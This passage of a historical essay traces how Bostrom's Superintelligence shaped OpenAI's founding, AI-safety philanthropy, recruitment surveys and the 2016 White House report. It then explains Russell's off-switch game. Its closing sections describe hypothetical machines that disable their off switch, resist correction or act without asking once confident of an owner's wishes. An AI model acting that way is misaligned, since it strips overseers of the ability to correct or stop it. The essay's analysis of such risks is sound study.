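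Musk made his pledge to FLI three days after the letter came out. The institute invited applications and in July chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million, most of it Musk's. Some teams planned to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them, and others worked on the economics of automation or on human control of weapons. The largest award, about $1.5 million, went to a new centre for AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge headed by Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended five months before his pledge.

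No known statement by Musk ties the gift to *Superintelligence*, though it looks like direct use of the book, and he had other reasons to give. FLI was founded a few months before the book appeared, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Tegmark and Russell would probably have held their conference and asked Musk for money even without it. The book gave them a respectable statement of the problem and gave Bostrom the standing to win the largest grant.

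### What the founders wrote to each other

Altman published his blog post on the dangers of machine intelligence in February. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). He asked whether Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers could earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

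Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June, which The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as its five governors. Three of the five had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous eleven months.

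Altman also suggested holding back a letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way, then publishing it with some remarks on the constraints the world would need. Musk replied to the email with "Agree on all".

That summer Altman invited a group of men to a private dinner to discuss AI and the future of humanity. *Book excerpt*, the opening of the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), describes Musk arriving late, as usual. By 20 November Altman had in mind a smaller board made up of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders to be chosen later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk questioned the nonprofit structure and wrote that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary American company. Musk later sued OpenAI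 for abandoning the nonprofit ideal, and OpenAI published this email in its defence. Axios reported that he told the jury the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money on it.

Most of the remaining emails are about money and staff. Greg Brockman, another founder, had drafted an announcement around a $100 million figure. Musk told him this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should say $1 billion. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On 8 December he reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and he asked Musk's permission to raise salaries. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders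 would spend up to $1 billion, though slowly at first. It also mentioned Bostrom's warning at that year's TED conference about keeping a superintelligent genie in its bottle.

Nobody mentions Bostrom or his book in these founding emails. Witnesses might have mentioned them at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days, according to Reuters' *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). Fortune reported that he referred to *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* on his first day. No testimony naming Bostrom or *Superintelligence* has surfaced in press coverage, although a full transcript could contain some.

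The verdict doesn't settle why the men founded OpenAI either. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to side with the company, whose lawyers had argued that Musk supported plans for a for-profit arm and sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

### Bostrom's argument, Larry Page or ambition

OpenAI's founders may have started it because they believed Bostrom's warnings about AI, but their plan was not his. Altman had praised Bostrom's book in February, and in June he wanted safety built in from the start. The proposed rule about dangerous technology would also make little sense if they thought AI harmless. But in a draft of the announcement, Musk wrote of spreading AI as widely as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills". Brockman later explained that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any bad one in check. This depends on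 a slow takeoff, because after a fast one no other AI would be capable enough to restrain the leader. Giving everyone such a machine also wouldn't help if nobody knew how to control it.

This objection reached the founders three weeks after the launch. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* and warned him that openness might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever accurately summarised the essay's argument that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup." This exchange is the clearest trace of Bostrom's reasoning in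 the emails, and that reasoning reached the founders through Alexander's essay.

Musk's own explanation is the "speciesist" quarrel with Larry Page. He told that story to the television host Tucker Carlson in 2023, before he sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial. The emails also suggest that the fear behind it was real. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Sutskever later reminded him that he had worried about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, creating an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can.

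Hao traces this fear back to Hassabis himself, who met Musk in 2012. On a visit to the SpaceX factory soon afterwards, Hassabis told Musk that advanced AI might threaten humanity and that a colony on Mars would be no refuge, because a superintelligence could follow people there. Musk therefore heard the warning from the head of the leading laboratory two years before Bostrom published it. After that conversation, Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, and he later met publishers in New York about writing his own book on threats of extinction.

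Sources disagree about when Musk quarrelled with Page. Hao and Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. *The New York Times* has placed it at his party in July 2015, which would be after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan. If the later date is right, the insult may have strengthened Musk's commitment but can't have started the project. In either case, Altman proposed the laboratory, and he had not quarrelled with Page. Neither he nor Musk wanted Google to develop advanced AI first.

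Hao gives a less flattering account of Altman in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*. She argues that he wanted to create an important AI laboratory but could not match Google's capital or head start, so he chose a nonprofit with a noble mission to attract researchers and public goodwill. She points to a 2013 post in which Altman quoted the line that "the most successful people build religions" and added that building a company seemed to be the best way to build a religion.

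The emails about recruitment fit this account well. Brockman recorded in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's first offer to its founding team was a salary of $175,000 and some Y Combinator stock. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the team was in high spirits and that its members were saying DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing" on their side. Altman remembers a simpler pitch, though a researcher could have found both appealing. "The pitch was just come build AGI," he said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025). He explained that hardly anyone respectable admitted to such an aim at the time, and that saying it aloud attracted original people.

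Of these explanations, rivalry with Google has the most support in the emails. Altman raised it in his first message, before there was anyone to recruit or a public to impress. Ambition and the competition for talent explain OpenAI's form, especially the billion-dollar figure and the emphasis on its mission. Bostrom's book contributed mostly indirectly, by arguing that the first to build superintelligence might gain control of the world, which made the rivalry seem far more important than ordinary business. Musk had also heard that idea from Hassabis, so he would probably have said yes to Altman without having read Bostrom. The book's effect on Altman is harder to judge, because less is known about what he thought before he read it.

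### Did Altman echo Musk to win him over?

Musk believes Altman fooled him. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that it was as if Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said about AI to gain his trust, but she is reporting Musk's account in his lawsuit. She made the claim in her own voice in March 2026, in Diary of CEO's *We Are Being Gaslit By AI Companies*. She said Altman was trying to persuade Musk to help found OpenAI when he wrote his February 2015 blog post, and that the post's language matches what Musk was saying at the time. If she is right, Altman's praise for Bostrom was symbolic use, because he recommended a book he knew Musk admired in a post he meant Musk to read.

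Altman's wording was similar to Musk's. Musk had called AI probably the "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, and four months later Altman called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman also had a motive to echo Musk, who had money and fame. He later said on a podcast that Musk had been a "talent magnet" for the young laboratory (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, observes that Altman played up the risks when this was useful and plays them down now that it isn't. But thezvi also thinks Altman stayed candid about the risks for longer than was good for his business.

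The dates give Hao's account less support. Altman's first known proposal to Musk came three months after the post, and Musk's reply reads as if the idea was new to him. But the June email about the regulation letter suggests that the two had already been discussing AI policy, so they may also have talked about a laboratory earlier. The post also contains much that Musk was not saying, such as Altman's reasoning from biological evolution and his view that an engineered virus was a more certain threat than AI. Both men had read and admired *Superintelligence*, which is an innocent explanation for the resemblance.

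Altman doesn't seem to have replied to this charge. Shortly before the books about him appeared, he wrote that none of them would be entirely accurate and that some people were "intent on twisting things", according to Mashable. He said he had cooperated only with Ashlee Vance and Keach Hagey, whose biography *The Optimist* also came out in 2025, and not with Hao. At the trial he rejected Musk's broader accusation that he had tried to "steal a charity" and said he found it difficult even to wrap his head around that framing, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

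The charge remains unproven. Altman could have believed what he wrote and also noticed that it would please Musk, and the emails don't rule this out.

### The argument that the warning backfired

In the early 2010s, people who worried about superintelligence wanted above all to avoid a race to build it. Some of them now suspect that they helped to start one. Applied to Bostrom's book, the argument goes like this:

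1. *Superintelligence* helped to convince Musk and Altman that superhuman AI was possible and that it mattered enormously who built it.
2. That conviction led them to found a laboratory.
3. The laboratory made the competition to build advanced AI faster or fiercer.
4. Faster competition leaves less time to learn how to control the result.
5. So the book made the disaster it describes more likely.

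The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the book convinced them, at least for Musk, who was frightened before he read it. The argument is stronger if it covers warnings in general, including the one Hassabis gave Musk in 2012. But then Bostrom shares the blame with many others, including Hassabis, who was running the laboratory that Musk feared.

The step from fear to founding a laboratory is easier to defend. A frightened reader could instead have funded safety research and pressed governments to regulate, and Musk did begin by funding research. But Bostrom had also told ambitious people that whoever came first might win everything, so it isn't surprising that some of them decided to be first. Altman's email of June 2015 shows that he put the laboratory first and wanted the regulation letter to wait.

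It is hard to deny that OpenAI intensified the competition. DeepMind was bidding for OpenAI's staff on the day the new lab opened. Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, later "supercharged development" in the field. Some of the people behind OpenAI also started rivals. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

Bostrom himself gives a reason to think this is dangerous. A laboratory with a long lead can stop to test its system and stay ahead, but one with a rival six months behind may lose its lead by stopping. Alexander made a related complaint in a Slate Star Codex essay within days of OpenAI's launch. He imagined an elite so worried about one country monopolising nuclear weapons that it sends every household instructions for building a bomb. The monopoly ends, but both hemispheres blow up soon afterwards. OpenAI soon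 became much less open, which answers the complaint about giving everyone dangerous knowledge but not the concern that competition discourages laboratories from stopping to test their systems.

The usual reply is that the race would have come anyway. Altman started from this idea in May 2015, and Musk repeated it in 2023, when he said that AGI seemed certain to arrive and that one could be only "a spectator or a participant". There is good evidence that the race would have happened without OpenAI. Google had already bought DeepMind, and Brockman's notes on pay show that Google, Facebook and Apple were all offering AI researchers large sums by early 2016. These companies would have kept competing even if Altman had never written to Musk. The founders could add that a second strong laboratory made it less likely that a single company would end up in control, which they had set out to prevent.

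AI that someone would have built anyway might have arrived the same year or ten years later. If Bostrom is right that the control problem may take longer to solve than AI itself, a delay of even a few years would be valuable, and a laboratory that shortened the wait did harm even if the race would have happened without it. The argument that someone will build AI anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because everyone who accepts it has a reason to join the race. Musk used it in 2023 to justify xAI, which he started to compete with OpenAI, the laboratory he and Altman had founded on the same reasoning eight years earlier.

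## 2015 to 2022: donors, recruits and free copies

Other rich people had paid for research on AI risk before Musk did, and some were more persistent. Books play a limited part in donors' accounts of how they came to take the risk seriously. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, credits a blog. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving, credits *Superintelligence*, though he had only skimmed it.

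### Jaan Tallinn and the blog

Tallinn told his story at a San Francisco conference for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), the moderator asks which early arguments persuaded him most. He cites recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that drives Bostrom's fast takeoff, and doesn't name a book. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965, but Tallinn came across it on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing.

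He had told Karnofsky much the same thing seven years earlier, three years before *Superintelligence* came out, in a conversation that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) put online. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

Tallinn also began donating early. According to doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, he gave about $200,000 in 2012 when he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he has given MIRI more than $1 million since 2015. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* puts his lifetime giving to AI safety at over $150 million, an unconfirmed estimate. His giving began before Bostrom's book came out, so the book can't have prompted it, though it may have encouraged him to continue.

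Tallinn says he checks arguments the way he checks code, by looking for a bug. If he can't find one, he gives the argument some probability. He then lends his reputation to ideas that people would otherwise ignore. His example is Huw Price, the philosopher who founded the Cambridge centre with him. Price had heard the arguments about extinction many times. By Tallinn's account, Price began to take them seriously only when he met someone known for practical work in software who believed them.

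### Holden Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky's case resembles Price's, but he documented it far more thoroughly. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes. He later ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advised Moskovitz and Tuna, and left in April 2024. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he describes nine years of thinking about AI risk.

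He first heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007 and found them fascinating. He accepted that a very powerful AI was possible and that it would not necessarily share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he considered this the most important fact about the organization. He assumed that computer scientists had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them.

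In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI, including his best guess at the main objection. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts in the world to achieve goals, but Karnofsky thought it might be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it, as a map application suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. His friends in technical jobs found this intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to had a good reply.

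Karnofsky became less confident in the hidden objections after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed to have no definite reasons to dismiss the risks, and to be either uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy began a preliminary investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that people were probably wrong to neglect the subject and that, if so, he hoped to make it a priority.

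Karnofsky calls the publication and reception of *Superintelligence* "the most dramatic update" in his thinking. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made nearly the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and no AI researcher used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

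For Karnofsky, the book served mainly as a test of whether experts had good objections that they were keeping to themselves. If they did, a famous book that many of them disliked should have drawn those objections out. When it didn't, he concluded that no established field had studied the question properly. The reaction to the book was good evidence that experts hadn't examined Bostrom's argument, but much weaker evidence that the argument was right, because a researcher who thinks the problem as remote as Andrew Ng did won't write a careful rebuttal even if there is one to be made.

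Open Philanthropy paused its investigation until after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Karnofsky didn't read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the meeting persuaded him that there were no strong objections. He then worried that, with the book's success and Musk's gift, the subject might already have all the money it needed. During 2015 Open Philanthropy looked closely at the grant competition Musk was funding and decided to contribute. It also hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped write the research paper that accompanied the letter, to survey the whole field. By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors.

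This case clearly reaches the fourth step on the five-step scale, since Karnofsky says the book and its reception changed his mind. It nearly reaches the fifth, because he also explains how that change led to a grant. But he was already leaning that way in June 2014, before the book was on sale. His other reasons included the rise of deep learning, which made agents look easier to build than he had thought, and improvements in how MIRI ran itself. Open Philanthropy would probably have started funding AI safety without *Superintelligence*, perhaps a year or two later and with less conviction.

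The influence of books on Moskovitz and Tuna themselves is harder to assess, because the detailed account comes from their adviser. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few people, including him, major weight in making them. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that donors gave more than $100 million across all causes on its recommendation in 2016. A book that changed one adviser's mind could therefore redirect a great deal of money, even if the donors had not read it.

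### Vitalik Buterin's tokens

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had managed Musk's grant, received a far larger gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He gave it SHIB, a joke currency that others had sent him during a speculative boom, and expected FLI to be able to sell only a small part of it. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that FLI turned the tokens into roughly $500 million. A second article on the same site, *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026), gives that figure as the combined total for FLI and another recipient, CryptoRelief. FLI's share is therefore uncertain, but even a tenth of $500 million would be five times Musk's pledge.

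Buterin's reported explanation is mostly about how he came to have the tokens and how little he thought they would sell for, and it mentions no book. He may have read Bostrom, and he evidently thought FLI worth supporting, but a sudden rise in the price of a joke currency explains the size of the gift better than anything he had read.

### What recruits said had influenced them

The donors funded people to work on AI risk, and books may have mattered more to these recruits than to the donors. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them working on or interested in protecting the long-term future. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy mainly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. It told them to expect about two hours of questions, and many took longer.

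Respondents first had to list whatever had most increased their "expected positive impact on the world", compared with people of similar ability and background, and then choose the four most important. Later they were asked how each of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups connected with effective altruism had affected them, on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot.

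Respondents gave 867 top factors in answer to the first question. Most were things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind, and only about 38 per cent were a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or group, according to Open Philanthropy. Within that 38 per cent, organisations received about 40 per cent of the mentions, people 30 per cent, writing 15 per cent and groups 10 per cent. Books, articles and blogs therefore made up roughly 6 per cent of all the top factors.

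The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer still ranked in the top group of influences, alongside 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and Bostrom's own institute at Oxford. The survey grouped Bostrom's writings together, so *Superintelligence* has no separate share. Under the main scoring system, no single influence received more than 10 per cent of the points.

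Bostrom's work did much worse as a first introduction to these ideas. Open Philanthropy found that a friend, relative or other personal contact had played some part in 36 per cent of first encounters. School and university classes accounted for 4 per cent, and Bostrom's work for less than that, which surprised Rose. Some respondents credited Wait But Why, a popular blog that had retold Bostrom's argument in a long post on superintelligence, which also drew on the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

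Bostrom ranks low as an introduction to AI risk but high as an influence, perhaps because people usually heard about the subject from someone else and read him afterwards. If so, *Superintelligence* gave committed newcomers the full argument but did little to attract them. The survey can't confirm that order, but its timing was good for detecting the book's effects, since the median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, a year after the book came out.

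Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was larger, had similar results. It was open to anyone in effective altruism, including people who cared mainly about global poverty or animals. It asked "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" and got 1,912 answers. Among those who joined in 2020, 15 per cent had first heard of the movement on a podcast, most often Sam Harris's. The survey also asked what had most helped respondents to do good, and let them choose several answers.

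| Survey question | Personal contacts | Organisations | Groups | Books and other writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: most important factors, counting only named people, organisations, works and groups | 30% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Rethink Priorities: where respondents first heard of effective altruism | 16% | 13% (80,000 Hours only) | Not compared here | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities: largest influences on their ability to do good, several answers allowed | 39% | 37% (80,000 Hours website only) | 26% | 22% (books only) |

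Most of the books that these respondents named were not about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 139 people gave details of the book through which they first heard of effective altruism. Half mentioned Peter Singer, and 35 per cent mentioned *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to the movement. The same two authors led in *EA Survey 2022*. These answers are to be expected from a question about effective altruism in general, so they don't show that *Superintelligence* failed to recruit people to AI safety.

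### Why the surveys cannot measure persuasion

Both surveys reached only people who had joined the field or come close to joining, so they missed readers who found Bostrom absurd, or who agreed with him and went back to their jobs. They therefore can't show what share of a book's readers it recruited. If twenty respondents said *Superintelligence* brought them into the field, they could be twenty out of a hundred readers or twenty out of a hundred thousand. Rose says the data are mostly about success stories.

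Open Philanthropy's sampling probably also favoured personal contacts over books. It invited people its advisers already knew, and somebody who reads alone is less likely to know those advisers than somebody who joined through friends. The larger survey had a similar problem, because a quarter of its respondents arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from about 13 per cent to 8.

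Respondents' answers also depended on the wording. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when people saw its name on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted. The survey wasn't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded other items on the list, so respondents may have wanted to please it. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

These faults can understate the influence of books as well as exaggerate it. Both surveys would miss an executive or a senator's aide who read *Superintelligence* and changed a policy but never had anything to do with effective altruism. The surveys are useful for comparing how insiders joined, and in both, people and organisations mattered more than books.

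### Free copies

Supporters of effective altruism nevertheless gave many books away. 80,000 Hours has offered a free book to people who subscribe to its newsletter, and student groups have handed copies to their members. One of the books was *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the coming century. The total cost of these giveaways and the number of recipients who finished their copies are unconfirmed. The published survey results don't separate free books from bought ones. The closest evidence comes from the 2019 survey, where about 5 per cent of 200 comments on personal contacts also mentioned a book, such as one the respondent had received from a friend.

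A donor who wanted to know whether a giveaway was worth the money would need to estimate the following:

cost per recruit = cost per copy ÷ (share of recipients who read it × share of those readers who change career because of it)

Suppose a copy costs $15, a fifth of recipients read it, and one reader in 200 later changes career. Each recruit costs $15,000, which a foundation might consider a bargain. But if nine in ten of those recruits would have joined anyway, each recruit the book adds costs $150,000. The higher figure may well be closer to the truth for a newsletter about careers that do good, since its subscribers are already interested in the subject. To find out, an organisation could offer the book to a random half of its new subscribers and compare the two halves a few years later.

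### Donors who pay to spread the argument

By 2020, arguments about AI risk and the funding to spread them were reinforcing each other. Karnofsky took AI risk more seriously after *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy then funded organisations that introduced other people to the same ideas. Some of those people read Bostrom and went to work for groups that Open Philanthropy also supported. Open Philanthropy then surveyed them to decide which efforts to fund next, with the stated aim of increasing the number of people like them.

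There is nothing sinister about people funding a cause they believe in, but it makes later evidence harder to interpret. In 2012 Karnofsky treated the absence of expert support as a reason to doubt MIRI. By 2022 the presence of experts was not an equally good reason to believe it, because donors who already accepted the argument were paying some of those experts' salaries.

Critics have accused the donors of manufacturing concern among the powerful. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some critics it quoted feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI was already causing. In 2024, Ahmed and co-authors wrote about the culture of AI safety and argued that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. In their account, career advice,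 online forums, forecasting and prize competitions help turn a set of moral convictions into a field that policymakers treat as expert.

Open Philanthropy's own survey supports part of this criticism. The funder carefully studied how to bring more people into a field, and found that organisations and personal ties do it best. An official who met several advisers worried about extinction might reasonably have thought they were independent of one another, even though the same donor had helped to pay for all of them.

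The donors' history is the best reply to the stronger charge that money created the concern. Tallinn accepted the argument when it was still an unpopular idea on a blog. Karnofsky resisted it for years, published his objections, and changed his mind before Open Philanthropy had spent anything substantial on it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared Bostrom's worry about control, was working for Google at the time, not for a safety charity. Defenders can also say that an argument isn't false because of who funds it, and that every cause with staff in Washington has someone paying them, as the AI companies pay theirs.

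This reply holds for the origin of the concern but not for its later reach. The donors didn't invent the fear of superintelligence, and they seem to have held it sincerely. But their money determined how many people could work on it full time, and how often officials met them compared with people worried about surveillance or lost jobs.

Buterin, one of the biggest donors, made a similar complaint in March 2026, long after FLI had sold the tokens he gave it. According to MEXC, he distanced himself from the institute's turn towards political lobbying, warned against centralised AI safety policies and preferred to reduce the risks through technology.

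## 2016 to 2022: Life 3.0, Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem among leaders

By 2016, donors and technology executives were spending money on the danger Bostrom described. Officials in Washington examined the same danger that year and concluded that it should have little effect on policy. Over the next four years, Tegmark, Russell and Christian published books on AI, and Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, on existential risks in general. A chief executive, a former president and a prime minister recommended or quoted these books.

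### The White House report of 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161. It also co-hosted five public workshops. The outcome was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (12 October 2016), which contains 23 recommendations on subjects from drones to school courses.

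The 2016 White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as translation, from general AI, which would match a person at every mental task. It described "a broad chasm" between the two and agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It described the intelligence explosion fairly, adding in a footnote that it might be impossible. It also mentioned that unnamed "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears. Musk and Gates are the obvious candidates.

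The 2016 White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund some research on more capable systems. On that reasoning, officials did not need to work out how likely a catastrophe was.

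The reasoning is sound but rests on a doubtful premise. Bostrom's treacherous turn involves a machine that passes every ordinary test, so practice with ordinary failures might not prepare anyone for it. A government that expected general AI within twenty years might also want to license large projects or negotiate with other countries, both of which would take a long time to arrange. The officials could set this aside because they thought they had decades. President Obama took the same view in an interview with *Wired* that month. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he thought it was prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, so that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

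The report cites a survey that Bostrom co-authored, but not *Superintelligence*. Half of the AI researchers who responded to the survey gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The officials had certainly heard of the book, because Stephen Smith attacked it in a public comment for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, saying that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. Another commenter, from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs".

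Bostrom also sent a comment, in which he proposed four research topics: supervising a learning system that gets little feedback, making sure people can interrupt it, stopping it from meeting its targets in destructive ways, and inferring what people want from what they do. The excerpt that MIRI chose from his comment doesn't mention extinction. All four topics were ordinary computer science, which a government could fund without accepting the arguments in his book.

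In the report, the officials urged AI researchers and safety professionals to build "a mature field of AI safety engineering", and MIRI called the report as a whole very promising. The recommendation looks like a success for Bostrom, but it could easily have come from his book's critics, who wanted safer machines for everyday reasons. Smith had asked for "AI Safety Engineering" by name in the same comment that dismissed Bostrom's argument.

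Some people thought the officials had been too calm. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked them for repeating a comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected they knew better but didn't want to alarm the public.

### Human Compatible and the off switch

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. He argued that engineers shouldn't give machines fixed goals, whereas Bostrom had asked how to give a superintelligent machine the right goal.

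In the usual approach, which he calls the standard model, engineers write down an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it achieves it. But people can't list everything they care about. A self-driving car told to be as safe as possible drives slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. If the engineers add comfort to the objective, they will still have left out something else. With a weak machine, they can notice the mistake and try again, but a machine much more capable than they are might resist correction, for the reasons Bostrom gave.

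Russell offered three principles in place of the standard model. He meant them to guide designers, not as rules to program into a machine.

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. To learn them, a machine could use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a score and the machine finds behaviour that scores highly. The inverse method infers from a person's behaviour the score they seem to be pursuing. The machine has to allow for mistakes, since a chess player who makes a losing move wasn't trying to lose.

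Russell's approach depends mostly on the second principle, and he and his colleagues at Berkeley had shown why in a 2016 paper on the "off-switch game". In the game, a machine has a plan but is uncertain whether its owner would like it. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or present the plan to the owner and let her decide whether to use the off switch.

Suppose a household machine is evaluating whether to sell the family's old car. It estimates a 50% chance that the owner would be pleased, which it values at +60, and a 50% chance that she would be upset, which it values at −40.

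| The machine's choice | If she would be pleased | If she would be upset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the car now | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her, and let her use the off switch | +60 | 0 | +30 |

Asking the owner is best, because she will stop the sale only if she dislikes it. The machine leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its own objective, which is to give her what she wants. In general, if U is the value of the plan to the owner, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average of U or less than zero.

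Suppose instead that engineers had built the machine to the standard model and programmed it to value selling the car at +60. It would expect +60 from selling and at most +60 from asking, so it would have nothing to learn from her. If she might try to switch it off, it would do better to disable the switch first.

### Objections to Russell's proposal

The best-known criticism was that Russell had misunderstood intelligence. He imagines a machine that removes acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and values, which would restrain it.

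Russell's answer is that sensible values don't follow from competence. His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which has the same reason to resist being switched off as Bostrom's machine working on the Riemann hypothesis. He made the same argument that October in an online debate with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought only a very foolish designer would build such a robot without safeguards. Like the orthogonality thesis, Russell's example shows only that such a dangerous machine is possible, while Mitchell's doubts were more about whether people would build one. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values, as she might have expected, but a system can know what people value without acting on it.

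The off-switch game faces a more technical and more serious objection. The machine defers to its owner only while it is unsure what she wants, and only if it trusts her judgement. Suppose she sometimes chooses wrongly, whether or not she ought to sell. In the example above, asking is still better than selling as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the machine has watched her for years and is 99 per cent sure that she wants to sell, selling at once is worth 59.0 on average, and asking is worth 59.4 if she never errs. If she is wrong even 1 per cent of the time, the machine does better to sell without asking.

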